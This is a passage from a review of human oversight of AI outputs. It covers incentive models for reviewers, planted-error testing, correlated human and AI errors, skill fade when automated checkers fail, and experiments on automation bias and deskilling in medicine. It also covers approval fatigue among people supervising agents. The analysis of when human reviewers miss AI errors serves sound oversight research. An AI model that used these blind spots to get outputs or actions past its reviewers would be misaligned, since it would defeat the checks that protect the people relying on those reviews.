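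In the simplest example, a worker chooses an effort level *x* between 0 and 1, which equals her chance of catching an error and costs her x²/2. With a reward R per correct output and an AI error rate e, she chooses x = R × e. To make her catch half of the errors, the employer must offer a reward of 25 when the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time and 50 when it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, although even full effort costs her only 0.5 in the same units. Random spot checks of ordinary work don't solve this, because the AI was right in nearly all of those cases too.

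Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant tasks in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus for correcting them. If 5 per cent of tasks are planted and the bonus is 10, the worker again catches half of the errors, however accurate the AI normally is. The bonus costs the employer an average of 0.25 per task, compared with about 25 under the first scheme. The AI must be wrong in these seeded cases because a correct recommendation would give the worker no reason to check, although it would show whether she raises false alarms.

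The scheme fails if a claims officer can tell the planted tasks from the ordinary ones. The model also leaves out professional pride and every other nonfinancial reason for doing a job well, so it probably exaggerates how fast she would stop reading. The direction of the predicted effect is therefore more credible than its size.

### Errors that coincide

Suppose a person finds 80 per cent of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant finds 70 per cent. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies the two miss rates, 20 and 30 per cent, and gets a joint miss rate of 6 per cent. On this basis Radpour argues that an AI with mediocre test scores can still make a laboratory much safer.

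As with the two people who verify a face match, that figure holds only if the AI's misses are unrelated to the person's. If the AI also misses everything the person misses, the joint miss rate is 20 per cent and the AI adds nothing. The joint rate can rise further if the person relaxes because the AI is watching. If she accepts its all-clear, the pair misses 30 per cent, the AI's own rate, which is more than she would have missed alone. Radpour considers uncritical deference the most dangerous case, but expects the AI's errors to remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses as long as the AI only advises.

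The data suggest that human and AI errors overlap more than they would if they were independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares panels of three human raters with AI models on judgements about AI behaviour. The panels were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the main model 65.3 per cent. At least one of them was right in 78 to 79 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 87 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, while the correlation between two different models' errors was 0.60. A human second opinion therefore added more than a second model's, but much less than it would have if human and model errors had been independent. The raters and the model answered separately, so deference cannot explain the overlap.

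Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, and that prompts pushing the models to reason differently turned the correlation negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task. People may also miss this overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who wrongly treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own and so counts the shared part twice. If the same clue misled them both, she would take the AI's agreement as confirmation.

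The joint error formula allows for shared errors as long as *m* is the operator's miss rate on the AI's own mistakes, which may be quite different from her miss rate on other errors. Suppose half of an insurer's claims are simple. The AI is wrong on 1 per cent of those, and the officer passes 10 per cent of its mistakes. On the complicated half, the AI is wrong on 9 per cent and the officer passes 50 per cent of its mistakes. Multiplying the plain averages, an error rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 30 per cent, gives 150 escaped errors in 10,000 claims. The true number is 230, of which 225 are on complicated claims, because the AI makes most of its mistakes where the officer is more likely to miss them.

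Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI in software security, expresses the difference as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

escape rate = average AI error rate × average miss rate + covariance of the two across cases

For the insurer this is 1.5 per cent plus 0.8 per cent, or 2.3 per cent. Ghanem also defines a *coincident-failure ratio* (ρ), the observed escape rate divided by the rate that independence would predict. For the insurer it is 2.3/1.5, or about 1.53. A ratio of 1 means that the AI and the operator fail independently. A higher ratio means that they tend to fail on the same cases, and a lower one that they tend to fail on different cases.

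To estimate the ratio, a tester assembles a *probe set* of the AI's own mistakes, errors planted independently of the AI, and correct cases as controls. The ratio is the operator's miss rate on the AI's mistakes divided by her miss rate on the planted errors. If the officer misses 46 of 100 AI mistakes and 30 of 100 planted errors, her ratio is 1.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.2. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each class of error, and again whenever the model changes.

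The ratio is easy to misread because an officer who misses 90 per cent of both planted and real errors has a perfect ratio of 1 but is nearly useless. The ratio will also exceed 1 if the planted errors are cruder than the real ones, even when she and the AI share no blind spot. Ghanem reports no experiment and presents the main claims as hypotheses, including that a reviewer's failures coincide with the AI's more often if she sees its verdict before recording her own.

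Differences between easy and hard cases also affect where a company should spend its money. Strigini and colleagues give an example with figures they call realistic in order of magnitude. It covers only patients with cancer, and 90 per cent of the X-rays are easy.

| X-rays | Software fails to mark the cancer | Reader misses it when the software marked it | Reader misses it when the software did not |
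|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Readers using the software miss 189 of every 1,000 cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on easy X-rays would reduce this only to 187, while the same improvement on difficult X-rays would reduce it to 171. Even with perfect software, readers would miss 166, because they dismiss some cancers that the software has marked. If readers missed 10 per cent of the easy cancers that the software marks, instead of 14 per cent, the total would fall to about 156 with the software unchanged. A company that had tested only the software would have no reason to try to reduce readers' errors in this way.

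The calculation assumes that the readers' behaviour stays the same, but Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive as the software improves. They also show that test scores depend on the mix of cases. In a trial in which 20 per cent of the X-rays are difficult, the same readers and software would miss 235 cancers per 1,000, so a tester has to adjust for the mix before applying the result to ordinary work.

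### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Operators may also have to work without automated help. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help them review changes to important software. The checker is sometimes unavailable, and the staff must then find errors themselves. In each period the organisation decides how much to spend on maintaining this ability, through training or by leaving staff some routine work as practice.

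Their model measures evidence by the square of d′, because the squares add when the sources are independent. General knowledge contributes 0.25, and the staff's trained skill and the checker add to it. The rate at which staff mistakenly reject correct changes is fixed at 5 per cent, so any gain in d′ increases the share of incorrect changes they catch.

A unit of trained skill improves detection less when the checker is better. Without a checker, it raises detection from 12.6 to 29.9 per cent. With the weakest of the paper's three checkers, it raises detection from 47.5 to 58.9 per cent, and with the strongest, from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent. The organisation buys skill only while each added unit is worth its cost, so it buys less once it has a better checker. The first thing it cuts altogether is practice by hand, which is slow and expensive.

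Then the checker fails. The table gives the detection rates that Gan and Gan's simulation produces after a long spell in which it worked.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Checker working | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
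| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These numbers are outputs of a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and were not observed in a workplace. In the model, staff lose 15 per cent of their skill each period, and the checker is down a fifth of the time, usually in long spells. Gan and Gan do not state how long a period is.

In the model, the organisation with the strongest checker bears all the harm from missed errors and foresees the loss of skill, so its choice isn't careless. The choice also works well on average. Over the long run, the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. An organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm lets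 its reserve run down further. With the middle checker, it detects 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for an organisation that bears all the harm.

Liability could therefore restore part of the reserve, but an organisation that wants a guaranteed minimum has to require it separately. Gan and Gan calculate that requiring the ability to detect at least half of the errors at any moment adds about 15 per cent to an organisation's costs with the strongest checker and nothing with either of the two weaker ones.

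Retraining people after the checker fails does not provide this minimum. Suppose the staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10 per cent of their skill per period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If they start at 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or above for all four periods, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. They can start lower if qualified help arrives sooner or if checking by hand during the failure keeps them in practice.

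The organisation can also accept more false alarms. If staff who use the strongest checker reject 20 per cent of correct changes instead of 5 per cent, they detect 50.6 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5 per cent. In some services, the organisation could delay decisions until the checker is back. The cheapest way to meet a minimum may therefore be a written rule for slowing down, with no extra training.

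The main result depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. When staff must keep their false-alarm rate below about 2.3 per cent, a weak checker can make skill more valuable. The model also assumes that human and automated evidence are independent, but the error correlations above cast doubt on this. An organisation might also find a training programme that replaces the lost practice cheaply. One observational study of colonoscopy found that doctors detected less without AI after they had begun using it, which is consistent with the model but does not show that lost skill was the cause.

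A related model puts the difficulty in how people learn. *The Institutional Window* (2026) restates a "reliability paradox" derived by Singh and colleagues, in which people learn only from cases where the AI fails. They gain skill on the cases they work themselves and lose it on the rest. To keep their skill constant, they must work the following share of cases themselves:

forgetting rate / (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

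If the learning rate is ten times the forgetting rate, people must work half of all cases when the AI fails 10 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent when it fails 1 per cent of the time. The share is also above 90 per cent in the paper's radiology example, which a hospital that bought AI to save time would probably not accept. The required share is lower if people also learn from checking correct outputs, which seems likely. Planted errors might also reduce it by giving people failures to practise on when the AI rarely makes mistakes.

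### Testing people with and without help

Gan and Gan also explain how to estimate these quantities, and the method is useful even to someone who doubts their model of spending. The tester gives the staff new cases with known answers, some wrong and some correct, once with the checker and once without.

In the paper's example, the organisation has the middle checker, and its staff raise false alarms on 5 per cent of correct cases whether they are tested with it or without it. With the checker they detect 91.1 per cent of errors, which gives a d′ of 2.993. Without it they detect 50.0 per cent, which gives a d′ of 1.645. The squares are 8.96 and 2.71, so the checker contributes 6.25. A test of people without the specialist training gives a baseline of 0.25, and subtracting this from 2.71 leaves 2.46 for trained skill. To detect 90 per cent of errors unaided at the same false-alarm rate, the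 staff would need a d′ of 2.926. That requires a trained skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times what they have.

The tester should also score the checker alone on the same cases. Suppose its squared d′ is 6.25, but staff using it reach a d′ of only 2.6. Their squared d′ has then risen by 4.05, when the checker could have added 6.25. Either its evidence overlaps with theirs or they use it badly, for instance by deferring to it when they should not. Some of the loss may also come from the interface, if it shows only the checker's pass or fail result without its confidence. Repeating the checker's test on current work would show whether it is still reliable.

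Estimating d′ precisely takes many cases. In this example, 100 wrong and 100 correct cases give a standard error of about 0.25. An unaided d′ of 1.645 then has a 95 per cent interval from about 1.16 to 2.14, which means detecting between 31 and 69 per cent of errors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Using 400 correct cases cuts the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms. Even the smaller test is large enough to distinguish this organisation from one that meets the 90 per cent target. It is too small to detect a single period's loss of skill, which would be 0.37 on the squared scale, compared with a standard error of about 0.8. To detect skill fade, a company would have to test over longer intervals or pool results across staff.

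Planted errors also measure only how well a team detects the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A team could be good at catching misread exclusions and still miss a new kind of fraud.

### Indicators for a working team

A test score doesn't explain itself. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review, each with an indicator that a company could track.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
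|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and regularly practises without the AI | Unaided catch rate on seeded faults, measured periodically |
| Time | She has longer to decide than a competent reviewer needs | Median review time compared with the time allowed; length of the queue |
| Information | She can see the evidence, its origin, the machine's uncertainty and the limits on what it may do | Audit of decision records for missing fields |
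| Judgement before verdict | She records her own view before she sees the machine's recommendation | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | She meets seeded faults and varying reliability, so that she keeps checking | Catch rate on seeded faults over time; override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate |
| Organisational independence | She and the accountable owner are outside the team that builds or runs the model | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
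| Authority to halt | She has a tested way to stop the system in time | Time to halt in exercises; log of drills |

Only the rows on competence and vigilance measure detection. The others mostly record whether the reviewer had a fair chance to detect anything. If a claims officer catches 30 per cent of seeded faults and her median review time is eight seconds, the company should first check whether the queue leaves her enough time.

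No row measures false alarms directly. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded fault, though her high override rate would reveal the problem. If the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a reviewer who rejects 2 per cent of its outputs at random would have the expected override rate, and only her low catch rate would show that she was missing almost every fault. A company should also record how often reviewers reject cases that it knows to be correct. Ghanem's probe set includes such cases, so the data would already exist.

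Ghanem adds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its outputs. That is a fair conclusion over thousands of decisions, but not over a week with only a few dozen. If the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, there is about a 36 per cent chance that 50 outputs in a row are all correct.

Ghanem would stop asking reviewers to approve each case when they cannot have enough time to do so. The machine would act alone within limits set by a named person, mainly on actions that the company can quickly undo, and people would audit a sample afterwards. Ghanem predicts that at high volume this would catch more errors than case-by-case approval, but nobody has tested the prediction as stated.

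These tests and indicators are designed for honest mistakes, but operators can also fail because of coercion or bad intent, so a security analysis must include those causes too.

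## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

The models predict how an operator's performance might change with the AI she checks, but most of their numbers are invented. Experimenters can measure the change by testing people under different conditions, such as with and without an AI's recommendation.

### People with AI compared with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published by mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as Nemo's claims officer does.

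They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.5 means that the average member of the better group scores at the 69th percentile of the other group. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In tasks that required a choice between set options, the loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

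The effect depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI with 73 per cent accuracy in several tasks. People identified 81 per cent of bird images correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, operators will become less useful as models overtake them at more tasks, unless something else about the arrangement changes.

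Newer evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, again shows a loss, although earlier results gave some reason to think the problem was going away. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis with an automated process that searches for new papers and extracts their results.

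| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Results that also cover the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

AI agents screened the papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and its human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models tested were probably no longer the latest.

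Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, include a measurement of the AI alone. The rest show whether AI helps people, which a company wants to know before it buys the AI. Once the AI prepares every claim, the company needs to know whether people improve on the AI's work, which those results can't show.

A negative g isn't a good enough reason to remove the operator. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together than either the person or the AI would alone. The meta-analyses test only the last. An officer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be worth having if she catches the most serious errors. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination when people and AI are about equally good, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.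 Results also vary so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any particular workplace.

### Professionals and wrong recommendations

An experimenter has to control when the AI is wrong to find out how well professionals catch its errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that had supposedly been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

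The AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first block of ten cases to 60 per cent, then 50 per cent and finally zero. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Participants were right in 81 per cent of cases in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who was right when the AI was wrong must have rejected its output, so 58 per cent is also their detection rate in the last block. Random guessing would have caught 50 per cent. Half of the participants classified each sound on their own before they saw the AI's answer, and these unaided judgements did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. From the second block onwards, participants' final answers were less accurate than the unaided ones. They could still hear the murmur,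 but the faulty AI's answers led some of them to abandon correct judgements.

In the first block, participants made the opposite mistake. The AI alone would have scored 90 per cent, but they lowered that by almost nine percentage points, to about 81 per cent. To do so, they must have rejected between about 10 per cent of its correct answers, if they caught none of its errors, and about 21 per cent, if they caught them all. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, *Why highly reliable decision support systems often lead to suboptimal performance*, for the point that overseers both miss errors and introduce new ones.

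Few participants noticed that the AI was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned a decline without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Participants lost confidence in their own judgement before they lost trust in the AI, even though their unaided judgement was as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves first. Companies probably can't rely on operators to report a failing model quickly.

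Experience had no detectable effect on the results, but only 11 participants were experienced physicians, so only a large difference would have shown up. The result still suggests that a hospital should not treat seniority as a substitute for a test.

Radiologists can also err by trusting the AI too little. In an experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's evidence as statistically independent of their own. This double counting is an assumption of a theoretical model in the previous section.

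An operator who is poor at telling good recommendations from bad ones can reject many of the good and accept many of the bad. These two experiments therefore do not contradict each other, even though the physicians seem to trust the AI too much and the radiologists too little. In signal detection terms, such an operator has low sensitivity, and moving her cut-off will not solve that. An instruction to be more sceptical would have hurt the physicians in the first block and helped them in the last.

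Whether people correct an error can depend on whether they think a human or an AI made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and randomly labelled the score as a human's or an AI's. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed it came from an AI. Because only the label differed, the quality of the grading cannot explain the result.

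This is another reason for anyone who tests operators to make seeded cases look like the AI's ordinary output, with its usual format and level of confidence.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

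There are three common explanations. Someone who rarely finds a target may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or direct their eyes less efficiently towards the features of targets. Each explanation suggests a different remedy.

Most of the obvious remedies have worked poorly. Becker and colleagues list earlier experiments in which researchers showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, split the display in two, or made them wait before answering, and the effect persisted each time. Filming people while they searched raised their overall detection rate but did not reduce the effect, which matters if an employer proposes using cameras to keep operators alert. Evidence on having two people search is mixed.

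Becker and colleagues tested whether planting extra targets helps people detect real ones. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates searched for a letter T among misshapen Ls. Each student completed a control block of 250 trials, 10 per cent of which contained a T, and another block that added 50 trials with feedback. About half of the students got the extra trials in one batch in the middle of the block, and half of those trials contained a T. For the other students, the extra trials were scattered through the block and all contained a T. On the ordinary trials, which were the only ones scored, students detected more targets when the block included extra trials, and the two methods worked about equally well. The effect was large by the usual standards (partial η² = 0.25, meaning that the added trials account for about a quarter of the variation in detection left over after other factors).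 False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent in every condition, so the students hadn't just become more willing to report a target.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets that nobody plants. In it, 160 students searched for either a T or an O, each present in 10 per cent of ordinary trials, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 planted targets were Ts and how many were Os. The effect size here is the average gain in detection divided by the standard deviation of the gains.

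| Share of planted targets that matched the real one | Effect on detection of the real one |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students who saw only planted Ts got better at finding Ts but not Os. An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students suggested why. Detection rose from 68 to 76 per cent with planted targets, but the students did not inspect more items before giving up. They looked earlier at items that resembled the target the researchers planted most often. Planting seems mainly to teach people what to look for, and to a lesser extent, if at all, to search longer.

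In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, the researchers withheld feedback on the planted trials from some of them. Detection of the more frequently planted target improved by about the same amount with or without feedback. Detection of the rarely planted target improved only with feedback, and then only a little. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback anyway, because a person who misses a planted target and isn't told doesn't learn that such targets exist.

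Seeded cases therefore change the performance they are supposed to measure. If an insurer keeps planting misread exclusions, its officers will probably get better at finding those, and their scores will become a worse measure of how well they catch other errors. The insurer could rotate the types of seeded error, occasionally test officers on a type it has never planted, and record that result separately.

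The researchers also added many extra trials, one for every five ordinary ones in the first experiment and one for every three in the second. At the lower rate, an officer who handles 200 claims a day would have 40 extra ones. These experiments don't show whether five a day would be enough. Letters on a screen are also much simpler than insurance claims. Becker and colleagues chose two targets with no features in common, which makes a failure to generalise more likely. They leave open whether planting a varied set of weapons, for example, would help people find other weapons.

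### Tests of remedies

Several proposals in earlier sections ask operators to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, on the theory that people who have already committed to an answer will treat the AI's as a second opinion. Schlicker and colleagues compared this procedure with showing the AI's answer first, with 24 participants in each group. Judging first did not improve diagnostic performance overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that judged first was right in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for the other group.

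One experiment of this size can't settle the matter, especially since the researchers had predicted the opposite result. But a company should test the procedure on its own staff before counting it as a safeguard. Recording a judgement first may be more valuable for measuring the AI's effect than for correcting it. In this experiment, the first judgements showed how well people performed unaided, and without them nobody would have known that the AI was making people perform worse than they did alone.

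The evidence on explanations is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither an explanation nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and suggested that researchers give these features less attention. In 2026 they found that people using AI gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. Explanations could have this effect without helping people catch the AI's errors, because when the AI is better than the person, an explanation that merely persuades her to follow its advice will raise her score.

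Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments are partly to blame. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found that the typical study had a single session, no practice, a median of 30 trials and no feedback telling participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 included a condition with feedback. Participants who had explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.31). For those who had both, the estimate was positive (0.30), although its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

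An explanation is plausibly more useful to someone who can find out whether it was good. The evidence is still thin because it consists of 24 results, and none of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback. The studies with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways, though the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics one at a time.

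They conclude that the literature has been too pessimistic about people working with AI, but that pessimism could equally be realistic for many jobs. A claims officer who wrongly approves a payout will probably never hear about it, much like the participants who got no feedback. Seeded cases that immediately show her the right answer might be her only regular source of feedback, which is a reason to use them even if nobody keeps a score.

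*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which non-experts doing a simulated medical task were less likely to take on the AI's bias when they saw a message about possible AI errors. Whether the AI tended towards false positives or false negatives had no detectable effect on people's willingness to follow it or on how well the warning worked. Doctors might respond differently, because to them a missed tumour and a needless biopsy are very different mistakes. The result is compatible with the older review in which training and instructions failed to prevent automation bias, since a warning can reduce a bias without removing it. A provider that advertises 96 per cent accuracy on the first screen is reassuring its users about the AI instead of warning them that it makes errors.

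Some of the more promising results come from dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better against both baselines. The earlier analysis had only four such results, too few to tell. The comparison is exploratory, and researchers may have divided the work in tasks that were easy to divide. The radiology experiment also supports dividing the work. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' errors in using AI predictions can be corrected, a hospital should send most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

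Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, develop a method for deciding which cases to automate and when to show people the AI's prediction. In their online fact-checking experiment, participants responded too little to the predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, roughly as the economic models of checking predict. This drop in effort gives a company a reason to consider hiding some predictions from its operators or automating the cases where the AI is confident. Automating those cases would be a large step for an insurer that has promised never to automate a payout. It would also leave operators with a harder mix of cases, so their detection rates before and after the change would not be comparable.

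### Approving what an agent does

Most of these experiments concern a single answer, such as a diagnosis or a grade. An operator who supervises an AI agent may have to approve dozens of actions during one job, and an action that looks harmless can be dangerous because of something the agent did ten steps earlier.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that this kind of oversight gradually damages the abilities it requires. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and its evidence comes from other people's work. It cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also cites accounts of "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop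 paying close attention to what they approve.

These observations make the argument plausible, but they don't show how often an operator approves a harmful action, or whether she does so more often in her sixth month than in her first. Using a shortcut also doesn't necessarily mean missing an error. Reading the plan instead of every line of code may be the best use of a developer's limited time if the agent nearly always follows its plan.

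An experiment could measure this fairly directly. Researchers would plant harmful actions in some of an agent's jobs, and vary the number of approval requests and the way the agent summarizes its work. They would count both the harmful actions that people approve and the harmless ones they block. The low-prevalence effect gives some reason to expect that people would do worse when only one request in fifty is harmful than in a short test with many harmful requests. Researchers would have to score the whole job as well as each approval decision, because an operator who approves a bad step but stops the agent before it does any damage should get some credit.

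### From thirty trials to a working year

Short experiments are poorly suited to studying rare errors. If an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a researcher needs about 5,000 decisions to collect 100 errors. Experimenters usually solve this by making the AI wrong much more often than a company would tolerate, as Schlicker and colleagues did. But frequent errors may keep participants more alert than a good model would, so laboratory detection rates could well overstate how often operators catch errors when their AI is nearly always right.

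Other differences could have the opposite effect. Becker's undergraduates took part for course credit, and no patient depended on the physicians' answers. A professional who is accountable for her decisions may try harder, and she has training and information that the experimenters left out. She also has months to learn where a particular model tends to fail. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on every trial, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI, provided they had informative signals to learn from. But over months of use, a professional may also get used to approving the model's recommendations, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show which effect is stronger.

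Controlled experiments can show that a detection rate isn't a fixed trait of the operator. The same students found more targets when the researchers planted some, and the same physicians' scores fell from 81 to 58 per cent as the AI deteriorated. A score therefore applies to a person using a particular model, screen and error rate, which supports Ghanem's advice to measure again whenever the model changes.

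A large employer could overcome some of these limits by experimenting on its own operations. It could give a randomly chosen half of its claims officers a new summary screen for three months, seed the same errors into both groups' work, and compare the detection and false-alarm rates. The participants would be trained officers handling real claims in their usual way. With 50 officers in each group and two seeded errors per officer per week, the employer would have about 1,300 observations per group, enough to detect a difference of several percentage points if officers do not differ too much from one another. It would not need to keep officers' names with the results.

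## Field studies and accident investigations

Field evidence is usually less tidy than an experiment of that kind, because researchers and investigators mostly arrive afterwards and judge how well people performed from records kept for other purposes. But the people in those records were doing their real jobs, often for months or years, and their mistakes affected patients, defendants and pedestrians.

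### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer, so the profession uses the rate to measure how well doctors perform the examination.

The adenoma detection rate differs from the detection rate used so far for claims officers, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. It falls if doctors miss more adenomas, but also if fewer patients have one.

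Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with those done on days when it was off in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

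Before the doctors began using the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The fall was very uneven across the centres.

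| Centre | Before the AI | Afterwards, on days without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

Without Centre 3, the fall is 4.5 points, with an interval from a 9.5-point fall to a 0.6-point rise. A centre that by chance had an unusually good autumn would probably have dropped back in the winter with or without an AI. Budzyń and colleagues say this effect, regression to the mean, may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest.

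The patients and the workload changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The analysis included 795 examinations from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from afterwards, some with AI and some without. The patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers could adjust for both, but in more than a third of cases they did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't rule out that busier doctors looked more quickly.

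The results from the "on" days make the skill-loss explanation harder to accept on its own. With the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, fewer than they had found without help a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. In a review of 20 trials, such tools usually raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so doctors with unchanged skill, seeing the same kind of patient, should have reached about 36 per cent. A healthier group of patients would lower the detection rate on both "on" and "off" days, as would a general decline in the doctors' attention.

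Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same numbers, that the trials may exaggerate how much the AI improves on ordinary care. The trials compare examinations with the AI to examinations without it by doctors who often use it, and using it may make those doctors perform worse without it.

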